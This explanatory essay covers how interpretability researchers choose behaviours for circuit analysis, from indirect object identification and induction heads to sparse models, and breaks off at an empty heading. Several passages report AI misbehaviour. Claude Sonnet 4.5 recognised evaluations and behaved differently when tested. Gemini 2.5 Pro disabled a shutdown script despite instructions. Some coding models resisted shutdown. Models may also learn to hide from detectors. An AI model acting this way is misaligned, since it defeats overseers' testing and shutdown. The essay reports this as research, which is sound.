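# Choosing model behaviours for circuit analysis: what makes a good case study

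## What circuit analysis is and what studying a model in the wild means

Circuit analysis explains how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. A researcher picks something the network does reliably, finds the internal parts responsible for it, and works out what each part contributes. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to turn a trained network's numbers into steps a person can follow, as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Most of this research is now on language models.

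A behaviour here is a regularity in a model's outputs on some describable set of inputs. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model learned to do this from training on text, and a circuit analysis tries to establish which parts of the model produce the behaviour, and how.

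### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Its one task is to predict the next token. For each prediction, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in the IOI sentence because the logit for "Mary" is higher.

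The residual stream runs from the input tokens to the output logits. At each position in the text, it is a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, that starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer of the model reads from this list and adds the result of its computation back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. Since layers only add to the stream, its final contents are the sum of the starting encoding and every layer's output.

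Two kinds of component do the writing. The first kind, attention heads, moves information between positions. A head computes a "query" at the current position and compares it with a "key" at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches, the more the head copies from its position. A separate computation determines what the head copies, so a researcher can study where a head gets its information separately from what it carries. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. In the IOI sentence, the model makes its prediction at the word "to", several words after "Mary", and only attention heads can bring the name to that position.

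Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information at one position and cannot move it to another. They are well suited to combining conditions. "Sundae" is a reasonable continuation of "ice cream" but not of "ice rink" or "clotted cream", so the model has to register both words at once. That probably happens in an MLP layer after a head has moved information about "ice" to the position of "cream". Researchers have had much less success in interpreting MLP layers than heads, which is partly why Elhage and colleagues left them out of their models. This suggests that some behaviours will be far easier to study than others.

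### Circuits and how researchers look for them

One run of a model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLP layers, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subset of that graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this definition to study IOI and noted that it is coarser than an older one from research on image models. In the older definition, the nodes are features, meaning directions or units inside the model that respond to a recognisable concept or pattern. Both definitions are still in use, and the survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats work based on either as circuit analysis.

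The word "responsible" makes the definition imprecise. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda calls the term "circuit" fuzzy and notes that almost every part of a model contributes a little to a given output, while a few parts contribute far more. The boundary of a circuit therefore depends partly on the threshold the researcher sets. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) acknowledge in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers don't usually claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of parts. A list of parts also doesn't explain how they produce the behaviour. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) reserve the word "localization" for finding which parts matter, and treat what those parts compute (the mechanism) as a further question.

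The crudest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model running. If the behaviour breaks down, the model was relying on that component. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences. Those sentences had three different names, whereas an IOI sentence repeats one. The average therefore kept the information that a name belongs in a certain slot, but not which name it was or whether it had appeared before.

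A small effect under ablation is harder to interpret than a large one. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads that normally do little on this task took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which this kind of backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation then shows only the remaining 30% or so, which makes an important head look minor.

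Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the numbers its components produce. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Patching isolates this difference because the prompts share everything else, including the language, the grammar and the fact that a place name should follow. Ablating the component would also remove any information it carries about these shared features. The researcher repeats the swap for every component of interest.

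The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. The experiment uses one prompt on which the model shows the behaviour (the clean prompt) and an altered one on which it does not (the corrupted prompt). Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a component C responds only when both A and B have responded, restoring A alone has no effect on C, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone stops C from responding. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting just one does no harm. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real models can contain both arrangements.

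This is a good reason to be cautious about single null results. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for people outside the field, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere in the model. That inference fails when C needs both inputs, because A carries the information even though patching A doesn't change the output.

Ordinary patching has another limitation, because a patched component passes its altered output to everything after it. Suppose A influences C. A may work entirely through B, or it may feed C directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A gives the same result in both cases. Path patching changes only what travels along a chosen route between components, so it can show whether a direct connection exists. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace which heads act directly on the logits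 and which act on other heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to hypotheses about any set of routes. The researcher marks the routes hypothesised to matter, feeds a different input through all the others, and measures how much the output changes.

The last tool involves no intervention at all. The model computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, and the stream is a sum. Apart from a normalisation step, then, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Direct logit attribution reads those terms off. For a single head, the push towards "Mary" over "John" is

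head's output · (vector for "Mary" − vector for "John"),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up, and the vectors come from the fixed matrix. The result shows which components write directly in favour of an answer. It misses any component whose influence runs through others, such as a head that detects that "John" has occurred twice.

Wang and colleagues used this projection to check their name-copying heads. The more attention a head gave to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They acknowledged that the normalisation step leaves these products wrongly scaled, but their attempts to correct for it gave similar correlations.

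### Induction heads

One small circuit is explained here first because it appears inside so many others. GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into two tokens, "N" and "athan". Given "N" alone, the model spreads probability over common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan", because the pair has already occurred in the text. More generally, the sequence [A][B] … [A] makes [B] more likely to come next.

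Two heads in different layers produce this effect. The first, a previous-token head, writes into the residual stream at "athan" that the preceding token was "N". At the second "N", the other head, called the induction head, forms a query that matches what the first head wrote, so it attends to "athan" and raises that token's logit. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in the model's training data. It needs at least two layers because the second head reads what the first has written, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones.

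Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later defined induction heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot predict from memorised phrases. They studied 34 models, ran more than 50,000 head ablations, and argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the tendency of models to predict better when they have more preceding text. They described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but at best correlational for large models.

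Even in a small model, the textbook two-head account of induction is right in outline but incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this minimal account on 100,000 excerpts of web text, in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. On their scale, an account scores 0% if it does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% if it matches the original model's error on every example. The minimal account scored 28.2%, leaving most of the measured effect on natural text unexplained. Allowing for extra routes through the first layer's heads raised the score to 48.6%, and the researchers then refined the account further.

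Induction heads also have functions other than continuing a sequence. In the IOI circuit, they help detect that "John" has already appeared.

### From toy models to GPT-2 small

Researchers first traced circuits in image-recognition networks. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. They were looking for patterns that would recur in larger models, and induction heads were one such pattern.

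The IOI paper of 2022 extended circuit analysis to a model built for ordinary use. GPT-2 small was tiny even by that year's standards, but nobody had designed it to be easy to interpret, which is what "in the wild" means in the paper's title. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads and described the work as, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. "In the wild" describes the model better than the prompts, which they generated from templates by filling the slots with random names, places and objects.

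Soon afterwards Nanda estimated that there were perhaps three published, well-understood circuits in language models, and said he wanted at least twenty. He granted that IOI could be criticised as a cherry-picked task on a very small model. He argued that each new example reveals something general about how networks are organised, as IOI had done with its backup heads. A well-understood circuit also gives researchers a known answer to check methods that take less effort against. By July 2024 he no longer recommended his list as a source of problems, because the field had moved on to tools it did not cover, notably sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later agenda with many authors, puts less weight on collecting circuits and more on improving the methods and working out how to apply them to specific goals.

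### Why the choice of behaviour is a research decision

A call for twenty circuits leaves open which twenty to study, and the choice matters because of how the methods work. Patching finds only what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of asking a model which country Angela Merkel leads and then which country Joe Biden leads. Swapping activations between the two prompts will identify the components that track the person, but it will miss any that establish that the answer should be a country, because those play the same role in both prompts.

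The IOI measurement has the same limit. Comparing the logits of "Mary" and "John" can explain why the model prefers one name to the other but, as Nanda notes, not why it expects a name rather than a word like "the". Explaining that would require other prompts and another comparison, and might well lead to a different circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues draw the strictest conclusion. They define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so choosing the dataset is part of choosing the behaviour. They warn that an explanation that holds on one dataset may transfer to another but in general does not, and they point to earlier findings that the same part of a network can behave very differently on different kinds of text. A head that copies names in IOI sentences could do something else entirely in a recipe or computer code, and studying more IOI sentences would not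 reveal it.

The choice of behaviour also affects whether there is a mechanism simple enough to understand. In Nanda's experience, a surprising number of behaviours depend mainly on a few components, but many others do not. Wang and colleagues improved their odds by choosing a linguistically meaningful task that a short rule can solve: of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause. Such a rule gives a researcher a definite hypothesis to look for inside the model. But nobody can write down a rule like this for most of what a language model does, so success on IOI is weak evidence about how often the same methods would succeed on a behaviour picked at random.

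## Choosing between toy models, clean tasks and behaviour as it occurs

A researcher chooses the model and the inputs separately. The model can be an ordinary trained one or a toy model, which is one that someone made very small, or trained on an artificial problem, to analyse it. The inputs can be text that people wrote for their own reasons or sentences that the researcher generated. The phrase "in the wild" doesn't distinguish between these two choices, and it described GPT-2 small better than it described the templated IOI prompts.

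| | Generated inputs | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| **Toy model** | A small network trained only on modular arithmetic; a two-layer model continuing repeated random tokens | The two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested on web text |
| **Ordinary trained model** | IOI in GPT-2 small | A chat model answering a query from a real user |

Handwritten prompts, such as those in Anthropic's case studies of its production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, fit neither column because they are neither templates nor found text. Most early circuit work belongs in the left-hand column. Here, "clean task" refers to the lower cell of that column, which covers studies of an ordinary model on generated prompts with one clear right answer.

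### What toy models offer

A toy model is easier to analyse because less can happen between input and output. In a one-layer language model, each MLP neuron's output goes straight into the logits, so a researcher can work out its effect from the weights. In GPT-2 small, a neuron in the first layer can also affect the logits through any of the eleven later layers.

Simplicity makes a complete explanation more likely but doesn't guarantee one, as the gaps in the textbook account of induction showed.

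Nanda released twelve small language models, with one to four layers, for others to study. One of his arguments for studying them is that circuits found in small models may recur in large ones. His main example is induction heads, which he and his colleagues found in every larger model they looked at. Whether other circuits recur in this way depends on how far different models converge on the same algorithms, which is an open question.

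Nanda also argued that toy models teach researchers how to reverse-engineer models. Researchers working on toy models learned to treat the residual stream as the central object and to separate where an attention head attends from what it copies, and both habits proved useful elsewhere. He was less sure of this argument, because some techniques that work well in toy models work less well in real ones.

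He also acknowledged that the goal is to understand real models, preferably very large ones, and that interpreting a toy model doesn't achieve this. He guessed that enough of what researchers learn from toy models carries over to real ones to justify a significant amount of work, provided that they test how much does.

Interference weights are one case where researchers tested whether a phenomenon seen in a toy model also occurs in a real one. These weights are unwanted connections between features that arise when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. They had been described in a toy network trained to imitate a larger one with a known structure. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, then reported finding one inside a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the model's training loss. The researchers believed this was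 the first such demonstration. They also found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, so keeping only the largest weights can miss important circuits. The phenomenon carried over from the toy setting, but that doesn't mean circuits in the larger model are easy to read.

Toy models are also useful for testing interpretability methods, because a researcher can know the true mechanism in advance and check whether the method recovers it. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) considered tools that replace parts of a model with simpler approximations. The replacement may produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, much as two sorting algorithms return the same list. This is hard to detect in an ordinary model because nobody knows the true mechanism.

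The practical value of toy models is mostly indirect. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of language models built differently from transformers. Nobody could have promised that benefit when choosing to study a two-layer network.

### Clean tasks and the streetlight problem

In a companion post to their IOI work, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research explained why they chose a larger model than earlier circuit studies had used. They wanted to learn what goes wrong at scale and whether interpreting large language models was hopeless. They accepted that a toy model would have allowed a more complete explanation. An ordinary model is harder to analyse because it also contains the machinery for everything else it does, but they thought lessons learned from one were more likely to hold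 for more capable models.

They paired the harder model with an easier task. It was algorithmic, meaning that a program could solve it in a few definite steps, unlike the loose associations between words that account for much of language modelling. They expected discrete steps to produce a circuit with discrete parts. They also thought such a task was more likely to depend mainly on one circuit, whereas a looser behaviour might come from several working together. Algorithmic prompts also follow a fixed scheme, so a researcher can generate hundreds of them and change one fact at a time, as patching requires.

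The team that studied indirect object identification (IOI) called the result "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see, as they had picked a behaviour they expected to be able to interpret. They warned that IOI was probably unrepresentative both of how easy interpretability is in general and of the behaviours people might most want to understand. They suspected that most language model behaviours consist of huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb, spread across many components.

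Collecting more circuits wouldn't remove this bias if researchers mostly publish on behaviours they expected to be able to explain. Selection may also distort the picture of what models contain. Choosing tasks with discrete steps and short answers favours findings about how attention heads copy and compare tokens over findings about what MLP layers do, which is less well understood.

Nanda suggests running a model over a large amount of text and looking for tokens that it predicts much better than a smaller model does. This can reduce the bias because it turns up behaviours that nobody thought of beforehand. The researcher still has to choose among them, however, and will be tempted to choose the tidy ones.

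### Behaviour on natural text

Researchers don't design the inputs when they study a behaviour in natural text. An explanation that holds there covers the behaviour as it occurs, so they don't have to argue that a template resembles it. But natural text lacks most of what makes a clean task convenient. A paragraph from a news article, for example, has no matching paragraph that differs in one fact, and often has no single wrong answer to compare with the right one.

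Researchers who study behaviour as it occurs may also have to explain single queries rather than whole tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes task-level circuits from query-level ones. To find a task-level circuit, researchers average each component's importance over a dataset such as the IOI prompts, which reduces the noise from individual examples. Averaging makes sense if the model does roughly the same thing on every prompt. The relevant computation may vary much more across ordinary user queries, so researchers have begun to look for a separate circuit for each one. Even a sparse and accurate query-level circuit may not show what the model would do with another query.

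Completeness suffers most here. Summing up several years of results, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers think that networks contain some legible structure and a long tail of messier heuristics. The legible structure accounts for the main qualitative features of a network's behaviour, but the heuristics also matter for performance. They think nearly all of the field's successes concern the legible structure. If they are right, a clean task selects inputs on which that structure dominates, and the heuristics matter more on natural text.

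### What a case study is for

How much these drawbacks matter depends on what researchers want from a case study, and they disagree about that. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting in complex environments over long chains of written reasoning.

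Under the new approach, researchers start by choosing a "North Star", a stepping stone towards making advanced AI go well. They then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that would show whether they were getting closer to the North Star. Proxy tasks can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to discover a hidden goal that others have trained into a model, or to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

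In the team's leading example, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that Anthropic ran its tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and on one stating that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then reappeared roughly 8% of the time. Nanda argues that a very simple intervention made the tests usable again, and that near-complete reverse-engineering contributed nothing to this result. However, the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts this but lists it as something to check.

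Nanda draws a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders, on which his team spent most of 2024. For the first half of that year, the team measured how accurately the extracted features could reconstruct a model's activations, and he thinks they learned little from this. Proxy tasks were more informative. Sparse autoencoders did well at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

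A case study under this programme may contain no circuit at all. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning first. It suggested that the model was confused about which of two incompatible instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they stopped there. (Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

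The team also no longer considers toy models or very small language models, such as GPT-2 small, promising places to explore. GPT-2 small represented real language models in 2022, so it has in effect moved up a row in the grid. The team argues that these models are so far from current systems that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. Good projects on them are still possible but need a stronger justification.

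*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an academic version of the pragmatic position. It contrasts the search for the one true algorithm inside a network with the view that explanations are useful models, judged by how well they let people predict and control the system. On this view, a partial circuit is acceptable if it predicts well.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal opinion. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the combined results can mislead. Opening the program in a debugger often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. He expects the difference to matter most where competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when researchers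 are trying to tell whether a model is scheming.

Gao also argues that understanding stays useful for longer than a fix. Future systems will probably differ from present ones, and someone who knows why a technique works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail. He denies that ambitious work lacks feedback, because researchers can measure whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

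Other critics object to choosing problems by their expected payoff, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it argues that curiosity already attracts more researchers than it should, so an additional researcher would do more good on a task with a test. A later objection is that the pragmatic programme can fail at both of its aims. Work on a model's internals is slow, and if it has to beat simple prompting on a chosen metric, the projects that survive will be those that improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

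Gao's essay also drew criticism. One commenter argued that no person could fully understand a large model, because it absorbs too much detail about the world. Answering even one question with certainty, on this view, would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter also saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than simple methods. A supporter replied that simple detectors are limited, because training a model against a detector rewards the model for hiding what the detector looks for, and that deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

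Neither side has much evidence on the point they disagree about. The evaluation-awareness result shows that one simple intervention worked on one important behaviour, which is weak evidence that the same will be true of the next. Gao cites no case in which a complete explanation settled a safety question about a frontier model, and Barez and colleagues note that the results of ambitious work still come mainly from small, controlled settings. They add that a team can combine the two programmes.

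The two positions, though, lead researchers to choose cases from opposite corners of the grid. A pragmatic researcher starts with a troubling behaviour in a capable model and accepts a partial answer, while an ambitious one will take a trivial behaviour in a tiny model if that allows a nearly complete explanation.

### Training models to be readable

The discussion of this trade-off has so far taken the model as given. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models whose computations are easier to trace. In a normal ("dense") model, each neuron has connections to thousands of others. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only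 about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it to a fixed standard, with everything else frozen at its average value over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in dense models of similar overall ability. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

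The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, with nodes as small as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either type of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

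A circuit for closing nested lists gave a more demanding test. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would treat a nested list as unnested if the list was long enough. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that researchers can learn about ordinary models by studying a mechanism found in a specially trained one.

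In his essay, Gao compares these results with the IOI circuit, in which every head has 64 channels and the MLP layers go unexplained. The sparse circuits have about half a dozen channels and neurons and explain behaviours he considers roughly as complex. He concedes the comparison is awkward, because Wang and colleagues interpreted an existing model and his team built new ones. In the grid, the sparse models belong in the top row and the tasks in the left-hand column.

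The selection of circuits was still biased towards easy cases. The researchers interpreted three of the 20 circuits by hand, at about a day's work each, and chose them because they looked simple. The circuit for tracking a variable's type was only partly readable.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models do better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Gao's forum post about the paper, asked how the method would scale to something like the goals behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far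 more than a few neurons and channels.

One proposed workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In a first experiment, the researchers altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The researchers suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important areas such as deception or refusal, which would bring the method closer to the aims of the pragmatic programme.

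Researchers disagree about whether the small circuits describe what the models really do. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on natural-language tasks, such as choosing the pronoun that matches a name, and then gave four lines of evidence that the search procedure finds unfaithful circuits. The procedure looks for any small set of parts that can do the task when everything else is frozen, but the intact model may do the task another way. Deleting the circuit shows that the model needs those parts, but it doesn't show that they work in the intact model as they do in isolation. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require a stricter test than theirs.

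*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. But special training may be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through those neurons.

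### Choosing by purpose

The practical rule is to decide what claim the study should support, then pick the simplest setting in which that claim could turn out to be false.

A beginner should choose a clean task in a small model, preferably one close to a published circuit, so that there is an answer to compare with. For his toy models, Nanda advised starting with Python code, which is more regular than prose. Whether the result generalises hardly matters at this stage. Working quickly matters more, and the DeepMind team's habit of stopping after about two weeks to ask whether a direction is working suits a beginner.

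Testing a method requires a known answer, so a toy model whose mechanism is already understood is a good choice. IOI is a less secure standard, because a method that disagrees with the published circuit may have found something that Wang and colleagues missed. A method that works on a toy model may still fail on an ordinary model, which is messier, so the natural next test is a clean task in a trained model.

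Showing that a principle is general takes evidence from more than one kind of setting. Toy models are a good place to find a candidate because the mechanism is easier to see there, but the same principle must then be found in models that haven't been simplified. Even induction heads have only partly met that standard. If a principle has been found only on templated prompts, that restriction should be included whenever the principle is stated.

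To answer a question about a deployed model, a researcher has to start with that model and the inputs that raised the question. Reading transcripts and varying the prompt come first, because they take little effort and are sometimes enough to answer the question, as they were with Gemini's shutdown script. If they aren't enough, a cleaned-up version of the behaviour can make patching possible. The researcher then has to check that the same components matter on the original inputs.

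## Finding candidate behaviours and screening them

After choosing a kind of model and a kind of input, researchers still need a particular behaviour to study. It helps to collect many more candidates than they need, because most will fail some simple check within an hour or so.

### Where candidates come from

The easiest way to find candidates is to read ordinary text and guess each next token. Redwood Research put a game online for this, in which the player guesses the most likely next token in a random passage of web text, sees the real one and moves on. When players feel sure of an answer, they can ask what rule they used, and that rule is a candidate. For instance, after "the Big Government Agency (", most people expect "BGA" and can say why.

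People are poor at guessing the next token, though. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) collected 18,530 guesses from 60 players, who were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, or roughly five hours of play, still scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with tokens, as it narrowed considerably on whole-word tokens. Even so, a small model correctly predicts many tokens that a reader would not have guessed, so a researcher who relies on guessing will miss the behaviours behind those predictions.

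Running the model over text and looking at its predictions avoids this problem. Nanda built a display that shows the ten most likely tokens at every position. However, most well-predicted tokens are dull, such as the second half of a common word or "York" after "New".

Comparing the model with a smaller one filters many of these out. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so subtracting the larger model's loss from the smaller model's shows how much better the larger one did. Nanda suggests cutting log probabilities off at −6, or about one chance in 400. Suppose the smaller model gives a token a log probability of −14 and the larger one gives it −7. The difference is 7, even though the larger model still gave the token less than one chance in a thousand. With the cut-off, both values count as −6 and the difference is zero. A token whose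 probability rises from 5% to 82% still scores 2.8 and goes to the top of the list.

The choice of smaller model affects which behaviours the comparison finds. Comparing a three-layer model with a four-layer one tends to find behaviours that may need an extra step of processing, while comparing an attention-only model with one of the same depth that has MLP layers tends to find behaviours that depend on MLPs.

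*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* began with a scan of code for places where a four-layer attention-only model did much better than a three-layer one. The clearest case the researchers found was predicting the next argument name in a docstring, which is a note inside a Python function that describes it, often with one line for each argument. The larger model got the name right about 75% of the time. Yet the circuit they traced seemed to need only three layers, and they later found that three-layer models with MLPs could do the task. A gap in loss is a good way to find a candidate behaviour, but it is weak evidence about why the smaller model fails.

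Researchers who already have a pattern in mind can search text for it with a regular expression, which is a formula describing a set of strings. The expression `([A-Z])\w+ ([A-Z])\w+ ([A-Z])\w+ \(\1\2\3\)` matches three capitalised words followed by their initials in brackets. Replacing `\1\2\3` with `[A-Z]{3}` matches any three capitals in the brackets. Dividing the first count by the second shows how often the bracketed capitals are the words' initials in real text. The search also collects natural examples and shows how common the pattern is, but it can't find patterns nobody has thought of.

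Researchers can also start inside the model. When a newcomer told Nanda he felt lost after loading a one-layer model, Nanda suggested browsing a website that shows the text that activates each neuron most strongly. A researcher who finds an interesting neuron can then use it to come up with a task to test.

### Redwood's request and Nanda's list

After studying IOI, Redwood's researchers were considering many more studies of the same kind, so in 2022 they asked the public for candidate tasks in a post titled *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*. They wanted tasks that met three conditions. The task should occur in the model's training data, ideally in a form that a regular expression could pick out. A simple heuristic should solve it, ideally one that someone could write as a Python function. And GPT-2 small, which they described as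 "frankly not that good at most things", should implement that heuristic.

They listed the tasks they already had:

- induction, as when a model repeats the later tokens of "Tchaikovsky" after seeing the name once
- acronyms
- IOI, along with a version that has more than two names
- writing an email address from a person's name and employer
- subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet" followed by "are"
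- continuing a series of citation numbers, such as [1] and then [2]
- inferring a person's surname from a relative's
- building an image's file name from its description

Induction and acronyms met the conditions best. IOI did less well because finding the relevant sentences in a corpus is harder when the search must recognise names and their roles.

Readers suggested other behaviours. After "from 1874 to", GPT-2 small proposes a later year, and after "from 30 degrees to" it proposes another temperature. After a clause beginning with "Either", it gives " or" a probability of around 40% to 60%. One reader noticed that when a quotation breaks off before "the Soviet dissenter said,", the model usually opens a second quotation. He reported probabilities of roughly 45% to 70% when the first part was obviously incomplete and only 5% to 20% when it looked like a whole sentence. This suggestion was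 unusually useful because it included a case in which the behaviour mostly disappears. Another reader proposed "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues later traced this task mostly to two heads.

Nanda's list of open problems, which drew heavily on Redwood's work, overlaps with this one. It includes acronyms, email addresses and pronouns, and adds tasks such as continuing "1, 2, 3, 4," and counting the objects in a description. He also graded the problems from A to D. An A should take a beginner with some preparation between a few days and two weeks, and a B should take at least several weeks. A C could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D is only a rough idea. He called these grades very rough guesses.

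A public table of the problems has the same title as the multi-author agenda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The table has a column for completed work, but few people filled it in, so a blank entry is poor evidence that a problem is still open.

He advised starting with a problem chosen for being tractable, learning the skills on it, and leaving less cherry-picked problems for later, even though those are the ones the field wants solved. He also advised against starting with a large model, which is slow and needs a more elaborate computing setup. By 2025 he was telling newcomers to start with projects of one to five days, and to "cheat" by extending a published paper, because it takes a long time to learn to judge which ideas are good.

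Redwood and Nanda disagreed about some tasks. Redwood's researchers were "less excited" about closing docstrings and parentheses, while Nanda included closing brackets and closing HTML tags among his starred problems, graded them B, and suggested tracking different kinds of bracket as an extension. Redwood gave no reason, but possibly it was because it had committed to GPT-2 small. Nanda pointed people interested in code towards other models because GPT-2 had not been trained on code. The docstring study doesn't resolve the disagreement, because predicting an argument's name is a different task from closing the docstring.

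Redwood and Nanda also differed over variations on known tasks. Redwood didn't particularly want close variations, although its own list had a few. Nanda offered eleven follow-up problems on IOI alone. They probably differed because Redwood wanted more behaviours to study, while Nanda was writing largely for people who had never done a study and would benefit from having an earlier result to compare with.

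Together, the request and the list contain most of the criteria researchers have used to screen candidates. Researchers use some to check that the behaviour exists and is what it appears to be, and others to check that patching and related methods will work on it.

### Checking that the behaviour is real

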